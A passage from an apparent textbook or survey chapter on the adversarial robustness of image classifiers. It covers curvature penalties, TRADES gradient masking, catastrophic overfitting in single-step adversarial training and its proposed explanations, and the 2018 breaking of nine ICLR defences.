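Flatness might be a by-product of something else that adversarial training does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tried to produce it directly. Their method, CURE, trains on ordinary images but adds a penalty on the change in the input gradient over a short distance h:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²

CURE uses a direction z in which curvature tends to be high. On a small residual network, it reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. On a wide network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. The paper describes these results as comparable to adversarial training, which is generous given gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 points, but CURE did recover most of the benefit without training on any adversarial examples.

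Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the departure from linearity across the whole budget. Their quantity is

γ(ε, x) = max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |

which is the largest error an attacker could make by extending the gradient in a straight line. They trained wide networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, so the gradient at the image said almost nothing about the rest of the budget. With four or more it fell to around 0.1. Weak attacks during training had produced contorted surfaces that hid adversarial examples from weak attacks; the single-step case is the most notorious.

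By the definition of γ, a permitted change δ can alter the loss by at most |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). Qin and colleagues trained networks to make both terms small, a method they call the local linearity regulariser (LLR). They compared it with adversarial training, CURE and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. All the networks below had the same design, and the attacks had a budget of 8/255.

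| Training method | Unaltered images | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranked first under the weak attack but third under the strongest, which targeted every wrong class in turn using a loss on the raw scores. It lost about 8 points from the weak attack to the strongest, while each of the other methods lost under 4. Testing with a weak attack had therefore slightly overestimated the robustness of even multi-step training.

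LLR is a less clean test of the hypothesis than CURE, because it also penalises the size of the gradient and searches the perturbation budget, much as an attack would, for the point where linearity fails most. But in both studies, penalising nonlinearity produced real robustness. Linearity alone is not enough. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues defeated with FGSM had a perfectly linear score, but its slope was too steep for its margin. When the score is close to linear, the gradient at the image predicts how the score changes across the whole budget, so the network is robust if the slope is also gentle enough.

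### From 47% to 75%

Researchers have since raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by more than half. They usually measure it with *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 by training on 300 million synthetic images, with ten PGD steps for each.

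*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a different top entry in the leaderboard's data, with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. This entry comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took an adversarially trained network that had scored 73.71% and added an operation that suppresses small variations of its internal features around their averages. This operation may also flatten the gradient wherever it acts. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradient, which gives some protection against an inflated score, but 73.71% is the safer figure for what training alone has achieved.

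Much of the gain in robustness since 2017 came from data and scale. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained with plain ten-step PGD still reaches only 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 22.29% at 16/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and expect robust accuracy to level off near 90% as scale increases. In a small study, people shown images altered to fool the best network also agreed with the original label only about 90% of the time, because some of the images no longer looked like their class. Part of the remaining error may therefore come from the test, which keeps the original label even when a change of 8/255 makes a horse look like something else.

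### What it costs

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found a mean accuracy of 87.49% on unaltered images, 7.59 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the mean gap was 17.47 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models do better but still average 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

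Compute is a bigger problem. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute. Their best model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading 2024 chips. Faster methods help only somewhat. Training a robust ImageNet model with LLR was five times faster than with adversarial training. Network size also matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every image.

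Longer training can reduce robustness. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a network for 200 epochs and found that its robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108, while its robust accuracy on training images kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later drops them because they raise the score of the wrong class. Soft labels like those used in distillation counteract this, and Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 when adversarial training uses them. Distillation did little on its own, but it can help when combined with adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary.

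Robustness in one norm also does little to guarantee robustness in another. The earlier linear score with m = 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 50 has a boundary 0.04 away in the max norm. If the weight is spread evenly over 3,072 values, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is about 2.2. If it all sits on one value, the ℓ2 distance is 0.04, and a small change to that value flips the prediction. Training only against the max norm does not favour the even spread. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) claims good results for adversarial training only in the norm used for training. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness across norms for leading CIFAR-10 models, though this figure comes from one independent researcher's own testing tool.

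### When multi-step training masks gradients

The first layer of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network shows both genuine robustness and a gradient problem. They trained the network with a budget of 0.3, and it kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. It had learned to use only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β), so it outputs zero for any pixel darker than a threshold of β/α and, for a brighter pixel, a value proportional to the excess over that threshold.

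Suppose the lowest threshold is 0.5. A pixel at 0.1 can reach at most 0.4, so no change the attacker can make to it has any effect, and its gradient is correctly zero. A pixel at 0.3 also has a zero gradient, but it can reach 0.6 and cross the threshold. PGD gets no signal from this pixel unless a random start lifts it above 0.5, which happens one time in six. The reported accuracies are consistent with some masking of this kind, since accuracy under 40-step PGD was 93.2% with one random start and 90.4% with twenty. However, more starts help against most networks, so the drop doesn't prove masking.

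The filters matter more for attacks in the ℓ2 norm, where the attacker may change a few pixels by a large amount. Mądry and colleagues reported that the network also kept quite good accuracy against ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. However, they measured this with PGD, which gets no useful gradient below the threshold, so the figure could be too high. When they built thresholds into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

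TRADES can go wrong more seriously. It minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where CE is the usual loss on the unaltered image, KL measures how far two sets of class probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the second term. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 twice with identical settings and different random seeds. One run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. The other looked better under PGD, at 28.7%, but had only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, the member of the set that needs no gradient, was enough to bring it down to 12.2%, and a plot of its loss surface was jagged.

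Li and colleagues trace this to the KL term. During training, the attack is meant to increase the difference between the two outputs, and the weight update is meant to reduce it. A network can reduce the measured difference by bending its surface so that the attack misses differences that still exist. In the bad run, accuracy on the altered training images at times exceeded accuracy on the originals, so the attack was helping the network. Some runs later recovered without intervention, but with slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images.

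How often this happens depends on the settings. Li and colleagues trained ten models at each setting and counted a run as masked when the model's accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 3, all ten runs were masked with batches of 128 images, seven with batches of 256 and none with batches of 512. Across the same three batch sizes, all 30 runs were masked with β = 1 and only one with β = 6. Bartoldson and colleagues also used the TRADES loss for their 74% model, with β = 5 and batches of 2,048. They report its accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, the attack that exposed the masked runs.

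## Single-step adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every PGD step needs its own gradient, whereas FGSM needs only one. But FGSM follows the network's own gradient, so training can lower the loss on FGSM examples either by making the network robust or by changing the gradient so that FGSM no longer finds perturbations that fool the network. Both happen, and a network that has become robust during training can lose all of that robustness within one epoch.

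### A low loss for the wrong reason

Alexey Kurakin and colleagues took single-step training to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards y_LL, the class that the network considers least likely:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

They trained an Inception v3 network on these examples with budgets up to 16/256. It withstood single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Since multi-step examples made on one network rarely fooled another, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that their network should be safe from an attacker who could not see its weights. Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin, later showed that such an attacker could still fool it.

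Their explanation starts from the training objective. Single-step training replaces the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula with the loss at the one point the attack reaches:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ]

A sufficiently flexible network can minimise this in at least two very different ways:

- In the robust minimum, no permitted change causes a high loss, so L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.
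- In the degenerate minimum, the loss is low where FGSM lands but high elsewhere within the budget, so L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y).

Suppose an image has one pixel with value 0.50, the perturbation budget is 0.05, and the network classifies the image correctly when the pixel is above 0.46 and incorrectly below it. The loss rises as the pixel gets darker, so FGSM lowers the value to 0.45 and finds an error. Training could correct this by moving the boundary below 0.45. It could instead add a ripple to the loss between 0.499 and 0.501, so that at 0.50 the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM would then raise the value to 0.55, where the loss is low, and miss the error that remains at 0.45.

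This is worse than overfitting to one kind of attack. If a network had only learned to resist Step-LL's perturbations, perturbations made on it would still fool other networks. Tramèr and colleagues found that examples made on an undefended Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while examples made on the adversarially trained version gave it 31.1%. They liken this to reward hacking, where an agent maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

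### Worse than a random direction

If the loss surface were close to linear, single-step and multi-step attacks would perturb an input in similar directions. The average cosine between the two perturbations was 0.13 on the undefended Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained network. The gradient had vanished in distillation, but here its mean norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and it pointed in a direction that didn't help the attacker. Step-LL reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on the undefended network, but only 7% on the trained one.

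The network looked robust when attacked using its own gradient. Its top-1 error, the share of images for which its highest-ranked class was wrong, was 22.0% without an attack and 26.6% under Step-LL. Examples transferred from Inception v4 gave a higher error, 36.3%, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues then designed an attack that moves away from the image before it computes the gradient:

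x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is random Gaussian noise

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

That is the FGSM version; for Step-LL, the attacker uses the gradient for y_LL with the sign reversed. In the one-pixel case with α = 0.025, the random step moves the pixel to 0.475 or 0.525, both outside the ripple, where the slope again points towards the boundary. The remaining 0.025 takes the pixel from 0.475 to 0.45, where the model makes an error, but from 0.525 it only takes the pixel back to 0.50. In an image, the random step likewise moves about half the pixels the wrong way, and the gradient step can only bring them back to where they started.

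Even with this handicap, the attack raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. All figures below are top-1 error rates at 16/256.

| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | Trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Step-LL, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

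Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one weakened the attack on the undefended network but strengthened it on the trained one. On the trained network, the gradient at the image was therefore a worse choice for the first step than a random direction. The effect was milder on a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way. The random step raised its error from 21.4% to 37.5%, but two gradient steps raised it to 41.6%.

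Adding the random step to training didn't solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained against this attack correctly classified over 90% of the attack's examples, but only 18.0% of those generated by 20-step PGD.

### Examples from networks that training cannot change

The degenerate minimum exists because the same weights determine both the attack and the network's response to it. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed as a remedy, takes some of the examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed:

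1. Choose a few networks that have already finished ordinary training.
2. For each batch, pick either one of them or the network in training at random as the source.
3. Compute Step-LL examples on the source and substitute them for half the images in the batch.
4. Update only the network in training.

Adversarial examples transfer between networks, so examples generated on the fixed networks approximate the inner maximum reasonably well, and the network being trained cannot weaken them. The fixed networks' gradients can also be computed in advance, so each batch takes less computation than in ordinary single-step training.

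For the Inception ResNet v2 network, the worst error across attacks transferred from networks outside the ensemble fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error on unaltered images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. Gradient masking also decreased. On two Inception v3 networks trained this way, Step-LL reached 13% and 18% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved, close to the 19% for an undefended network. Two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step.

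But against an attacker with access to the weights, the new networks did about as badly as Kurakin and colleagues' networks under the random-step and multi-step attacks. Ensemble training had made the gradient informative again, but following it still led to images that the networks misclassified. The method was meant to resist transfer attacks, and in the first round of a 2017 competition restricted to such attacks, the Inception ResNet v2 network came first of 70 entries with 95.3% accuracy. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without an attack.

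### A robust network in six minutes

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, found that single-step training could work against white-box attackers, although researchers had regarded it as a failure. They started FGSM from a point drawn uniformly from the whole perturbation budget, took a step of length α, and clipped the result to the budget. Tramèr and colleagues' earlier random step had moved every pixel by a fixed amount and left only half the budget for the gradient step.

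On MNIST, training with the older random step gave an average PGD accuracy of 34.58% over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 36 points. The new version gave 86.21%, with a standard deviation under one point.

Wong and colleagues obtained the following results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The PGD attack took 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

| Training attack | Starting point | Step size | Unaltered images | PGD |
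|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM | random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM | random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes each on one graphics card, and the PGD run took 69 minutes. With a shorter schedule of 15 epochs, FGSM training reached 45% in six minutes.

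Since PGD accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, Wong and colleagues also trained two small MNIST networks whose robust accuracy could be calculated exactly. At a budget of 0.1, it was 96.8% for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. No attack within that budget can lower either number, so single-step training can produce a robust network, at least for a small network and an easy dataset.

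In the runs that ended at 0.00%, accuracy under PGD rose as usual and then fell to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM improved. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from the slow decline on test images that Wei and colleagues studied in multi-step training.

The drop is so abrupt that a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch is enough to detect it. A defender can then stop training and keep an earlier version of the network. With FGSM started from the image itself, this early stopping gave 38.86% accuracy against PGD, but only 71.14% on unaltered images, because training had ended too soon.

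### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly when the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, therefore measured how much the direction of the gradient varies. Their gradient alignment is

E_(x,y),η [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is drawn uniformly from the perturbation budget. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget, and about 0 if the gradient at a random nearby point is typically at right angles to the gradient at the image.

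They trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. For the first 22 or so epochs, the loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single step was finding nearly the worst case. Around epoch 23, everything changed within one epoch:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
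| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time. Kurakin and colleagues' fully trained network had shown the same misalignment, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it appear in a network that had been robust.

Catastrophic overfitting also occurred in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. Each filter compares a small pattern with every patch of the image, and a ReLU passes the result on only when it is positive. During the overfitting, one filter turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and its weights grew much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

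With a filter like this, a small change to the image can sharply change the gradient's direction, because only the patches where the filter's ReLU is on contribute to the gradient. Suppose an image has 100 non-overlapping patches, equally weighted in the output. The filter is on for 2 patches of the original image and for 50 once the attacker adds noise, with 1 patch in common. The cosine between the two gradients is the number of shared patches divided by the geometric mean of the two counts, or 1/√(2 × 50) = 0.1. The gradient at the original image therefore gives almost no information about the dozens of patches that a small change would switch on.

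The small network also shows why single-step training starts well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that its gradient alignment is at least 0.5 when it has random initial weights and many filters and patches, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. FGSM is a good attack at this stage, and the network learns from it until training produces weights that make the loss surface curved.

### Why a random start only delays the collapse

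Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit of the random start to the more varied perturbations it produces. When FGSM starts from the image itself, it changes every pixel by the full budget, so it only produces examples at the corners of the permitted region. A network could learn to classify those examples correctly while misclassifying points between them. They found some support for this in networks that had catastrophically overfitted, where PGD tended to stop at changes smaller than the full budget.

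Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training needs varied perturbations by running ten-step PGD and then moving each perturbation to a corner of the allowed region. This should have lowered accuracy if variety mattered, but the network reached 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners is therefore safe when the attack chooses the right ones.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Some pixels start on the wrong side and don't reach the edge of the budget. For an image with d pixel values and a step of length α, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation is at most

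√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With α = 1.25ε, the step size that worked best, the formula gives a length 0.89 times that of an ordinary FGSM perturbation, equivalent to moving every pixel by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. The error in a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so it falls by about a fifth. At α = 2ε, where Wong and colleagues' random start failed, the formula gives the full length √d·ε, because a step that long reaches the edge from any starting point.

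If perturbation length matters rather than randomness, FGSM with a shorter step should work just as well without a random start. Training with early stopping and a step of 7/255 from the original image gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD. The random start gave 45.60%, and the full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%.

Shorter perturbations make the linear approximation more accurate but don't stop the loss surface from becoming more curved. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest perturbation budget at which training succeeded from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 PGD accuracy was again zero. At 16/255, early stopping preserved an accuracy of 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large enough budgets.

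The ImageNet results fit this account less well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 and 4/255, even with plain FGSM. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the opposite of what the length argument would lead us to expect. They could not repeat the run with other random seeds, so this may have been chance.

### Penalising gradients that disagree

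GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds the missing alignment to the training loss:

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and each update uses a new random η. The penalty discourages the bent surface that the degenerate minimum requires. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, so the network cannot reduce the penalty simply by making them smaller. CURE, the curvature penalty in the previous section, does depend on their length.

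GradAlign needs only one extra random point instead of an iterative search, but it requires differentiating a gradient, and training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. With GradAlign, FGSM training no longer collapsed at budgets up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and its robustness came close to that of ten-step PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also report no collapse at 24/255 and 32/255, or in runs of 200 epochs.

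Later results for GradAlign are less favourable. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods at 16/255 and reports that GradAlign collapsed in all three CIFAR-10 runs. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 33.12% and ended at zero. The penalty strength and training schedule could explain the difference from earlier results, but a defender who uses GradAlign at a large perturbation budget should still check the network with PGD.

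### Errors between the image and the training point

FGSM can also step past the changes that fool a network. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. When they stepped against the gradient, accuracy was high at 2/255 and fell at 6/255. The network was wrong at points between the image and where the training attack always landed, which fits the small PGD changes that Wong and colleagues had seen. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting because the network is right only at certain sizes of change.

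The training method SORA shortens the attack step when the loss surface curves and draws a random step length for each pixel. It detects curvature by measuring the cosine between the gradient used to create an adversarial example and the gradient at that example. Single-step training already computes nearly everything this requires, so the measurement adds almost no computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

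### Weights that drift

These studies describe the surface before and after the collapse, but not how the weights got from one to the other or why training did not bring them back. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined this by retraining a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved both the current weights and a running average of past weights.

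Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46%, which is not very surprising because each new batch contributes only 0.05% to the average and the latest 100 batches make up about 5% of it.

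Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average, w the current weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, increasing α from 0 to 1 removed 69–77% of the PGD accuracy but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that training barely pushes the weights back toward the robust region, so they drift away from it under the random noise of the updates.

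The measurement may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to give some probability to the wrong classes. Under the usual convention, the right class gets a target of 0.64 and each of the other nine gets 0.04. The loss then cannot fall below about 1.44, and it is 2.30 when the network gives all ten classes equal probability. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a band of 7.5% either way covers roughly a third of the range between those two values.

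The argument about random wandering also fails for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan measured the drift. The argument depends on the drift having no persistent direction, but Pan states that in plain FGSM training it has one, which eventually shifts the average too. Resetting the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images dropped by more than 8 points gave plain FGSM training 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than existing results from averaged weights.

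The reset worked when combined with extra loss terms that keep the outputs for original and altered images close. With those terms, two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with resets enabled. The average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%, about the same as multi-step training with averaged weights. However, the reset never happened in three of the four successful runs, so most of the evidence for it comes from the remaining run and a few controls.

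Pan's frequent checkpoints also show that tests that use little compute can mislead. During the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so a defender who had checked the network with that attack would have thought it was improving. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions was a better warning sign, as it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse.

### Perturbations as a clue to the label

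Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to some training images and labels them all with a chosen class. The trained network predicts that class when an image contains the trigger and otherwise works normally. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation could also contain information about the label. A network that learned to use this information would do well on FGSM examples without becoming robust.

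One collapsed network, trained on CIFAR-100, classified 39.40% of unaltered images correctly and 47.41% of FGSM examples, so the single-step perturbation raised its accuracy. Under ten-step PGD, it classified none correctly.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the mechanism in networks trained at 16/255, mostly on CIFAR-10, and report three kinds of evidence:

- Before the collapse, perturbations for different classes had clearly different distributions. Afterwards the distributions overlapped completely. Zhao and colleagues infer that the gradient was now coming mainly from a separate pathway through the network, which responds to perturbations and not to the objects in the image.
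- Training with a term that discouraged perturbations from sharing a pattern within each class prevented the collapse. Final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 33.99% instead of zero. They take this as confirmation that class-specific triggers exist.
- Collapsed networks had some weights far from the average of their layer. A penalty on these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs, whereas an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights did not.

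*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* attributes catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training.

The backdoor account explains the rise in FGSM accuracy well, but the evidence for triggers is indirect. If perturbations for different classes overlap completely, it is hard to see how they could identify the class. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. Suppressing shared patterns prevents the collapse, but this does not show that the patterns cause it, because a shorter FGSM step also prevents it at 8/255 without targeting any pattern.

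Avoiding the collapse does not guarantee much robustness. Training with the outlier penalty and random-start FGSM gave a final accuracy of 36.21% under ten-step PGD but 15.70% under AutoAttack, well below the 22.29% that plain ten-step PGD training gives a small network at the same budget. Accuracy reached 22.21% when Zhao and colleagues combined the penalty with a different single-step method, which starts each attack from an average of earlier perturbations.

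### Whether the explanations conflict

The two accounts are largely compatible. Pan traces how the weights move, while Zhao and colleagues describe what the network does with its input after the collapse. The weights could drift into a state where a separate pathway handles FGSM examples.

The accounts differ over whether training favours the collapsed state. On the backdoor account, each perturbation gives the network a clue to the label, which should lower its loss on FGSM examples and so draw the weights towards collapse. Pan found little change in the loss and infers that little pulls the weights in either direction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run supports the backdoor account on this point, because accuracy under the training attack doubled within an epoch. A falling loss would also explain why the drift in plain FGSM training persists in one direction. But the loss might fall only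 once the collapse is under way, in which case noise could still start it.

The other disagreement is about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlying weights make up most of the harmful pathway. Pan concludes that the damage is spread across the network, because restoring the blocks of weights that had changed most in a collapsed network raised its PGD accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This result is evidence against a compact pathway but does not rule one out, because Pan restored whole blocks rather than individual outliers and used a perturbation budget of 8/255, while Zhao and colleagues mostly used 16/255.

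Pan's paper is also a recent single-author preprint based on few training runs, so its figures need independent confirmation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found one filter responsible for catastrophic overfitting in their four-filter network but could not identify which filters were responsible in deep networks. Resetting only the outlying weights of a collapsed deep network would repeat their test at the scale where the two accounts differ.

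## The nine ICLR 2018 defences

A network trained with FGSM can learn a misleading gradient without anyone planning it. Adding a step with no usable derivative to the classifier can have the same effect, and by 2018 many designers had done this, mostly by accident. That year Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from papers accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

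### Which papers, and on whose terms

Athalye and colleagues said in their conference talk that ICLR 2018 had accepted thirteen papers on defences. They selected the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They excluded ensemble adversarial training, for example, because Tramèr and colleagues had proposed it only against black-box attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested each defence under the white-box threat model set out in its own paper. If a defence used random numbers, the attacker knew their distribution but not the numbers drawn. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any misclassification as a success. On ImageNet, they attempted a harder task, which was to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class for each of 1,000 images. They also reproduced the original claims using the weaker attacks from the defence papers,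 so it is unlikely that they had rebuilt the defences badly. They shared their results with the researchers who had proposed the defences.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget of the new attack | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 80% | 30% |
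| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.05 (ℓ2) | over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | none | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | given as a graph | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | over 95% | 55% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 45.8% | 47% |
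| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 16% | 15% |

The claimed figures come from the defenders' own attacks, which sometimes used different budgets. The two ℓ2 budgets are in different units. The one for input transformations is a root-mean-square change per pixel value, while the one for Defense-GAN is the straight-line distance divided by the number of pixels. PixelDefend counts as completely broken because its accuracy under attack is no better than the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

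The study by Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award at ICML, another leading conference. Its three types of obfuscated gradient (shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding) are still standard teaching material, for instance in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on the linearity of neural networks, where many tiny changes add up to a large one. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, tried to break that linearity at the input. Their defence replaces each pixel value x with a list of l bits:

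τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, 0.66 is above the thresholds at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.6 but below the one at 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. Every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 has the same code. Each bit therefore has a derivative of zero everywhere except at its own threshold, where it jumps and has no derivative. The chain rule multiplies the rest of the network's gradient by these zeros, so PGD on the pixels doesn't move from its starting point.

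Ordinary gradient descent does not work on discrete codes, so Buckman and colleagues devised logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), an attack that searches over the codes. Under LS-PGA at 0.031, a network with the encoding and ordinary training kept 50% accuracy. After adversarial training on seven-step LS-PGA examples, they reported 79.16%, which is higher than the 75.28% of the top entry that Bunzel found on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026.

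Their own measurements included a sign of gradient masking that should have worried them. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack had. The single-step ImageNet network had shown the same sign.

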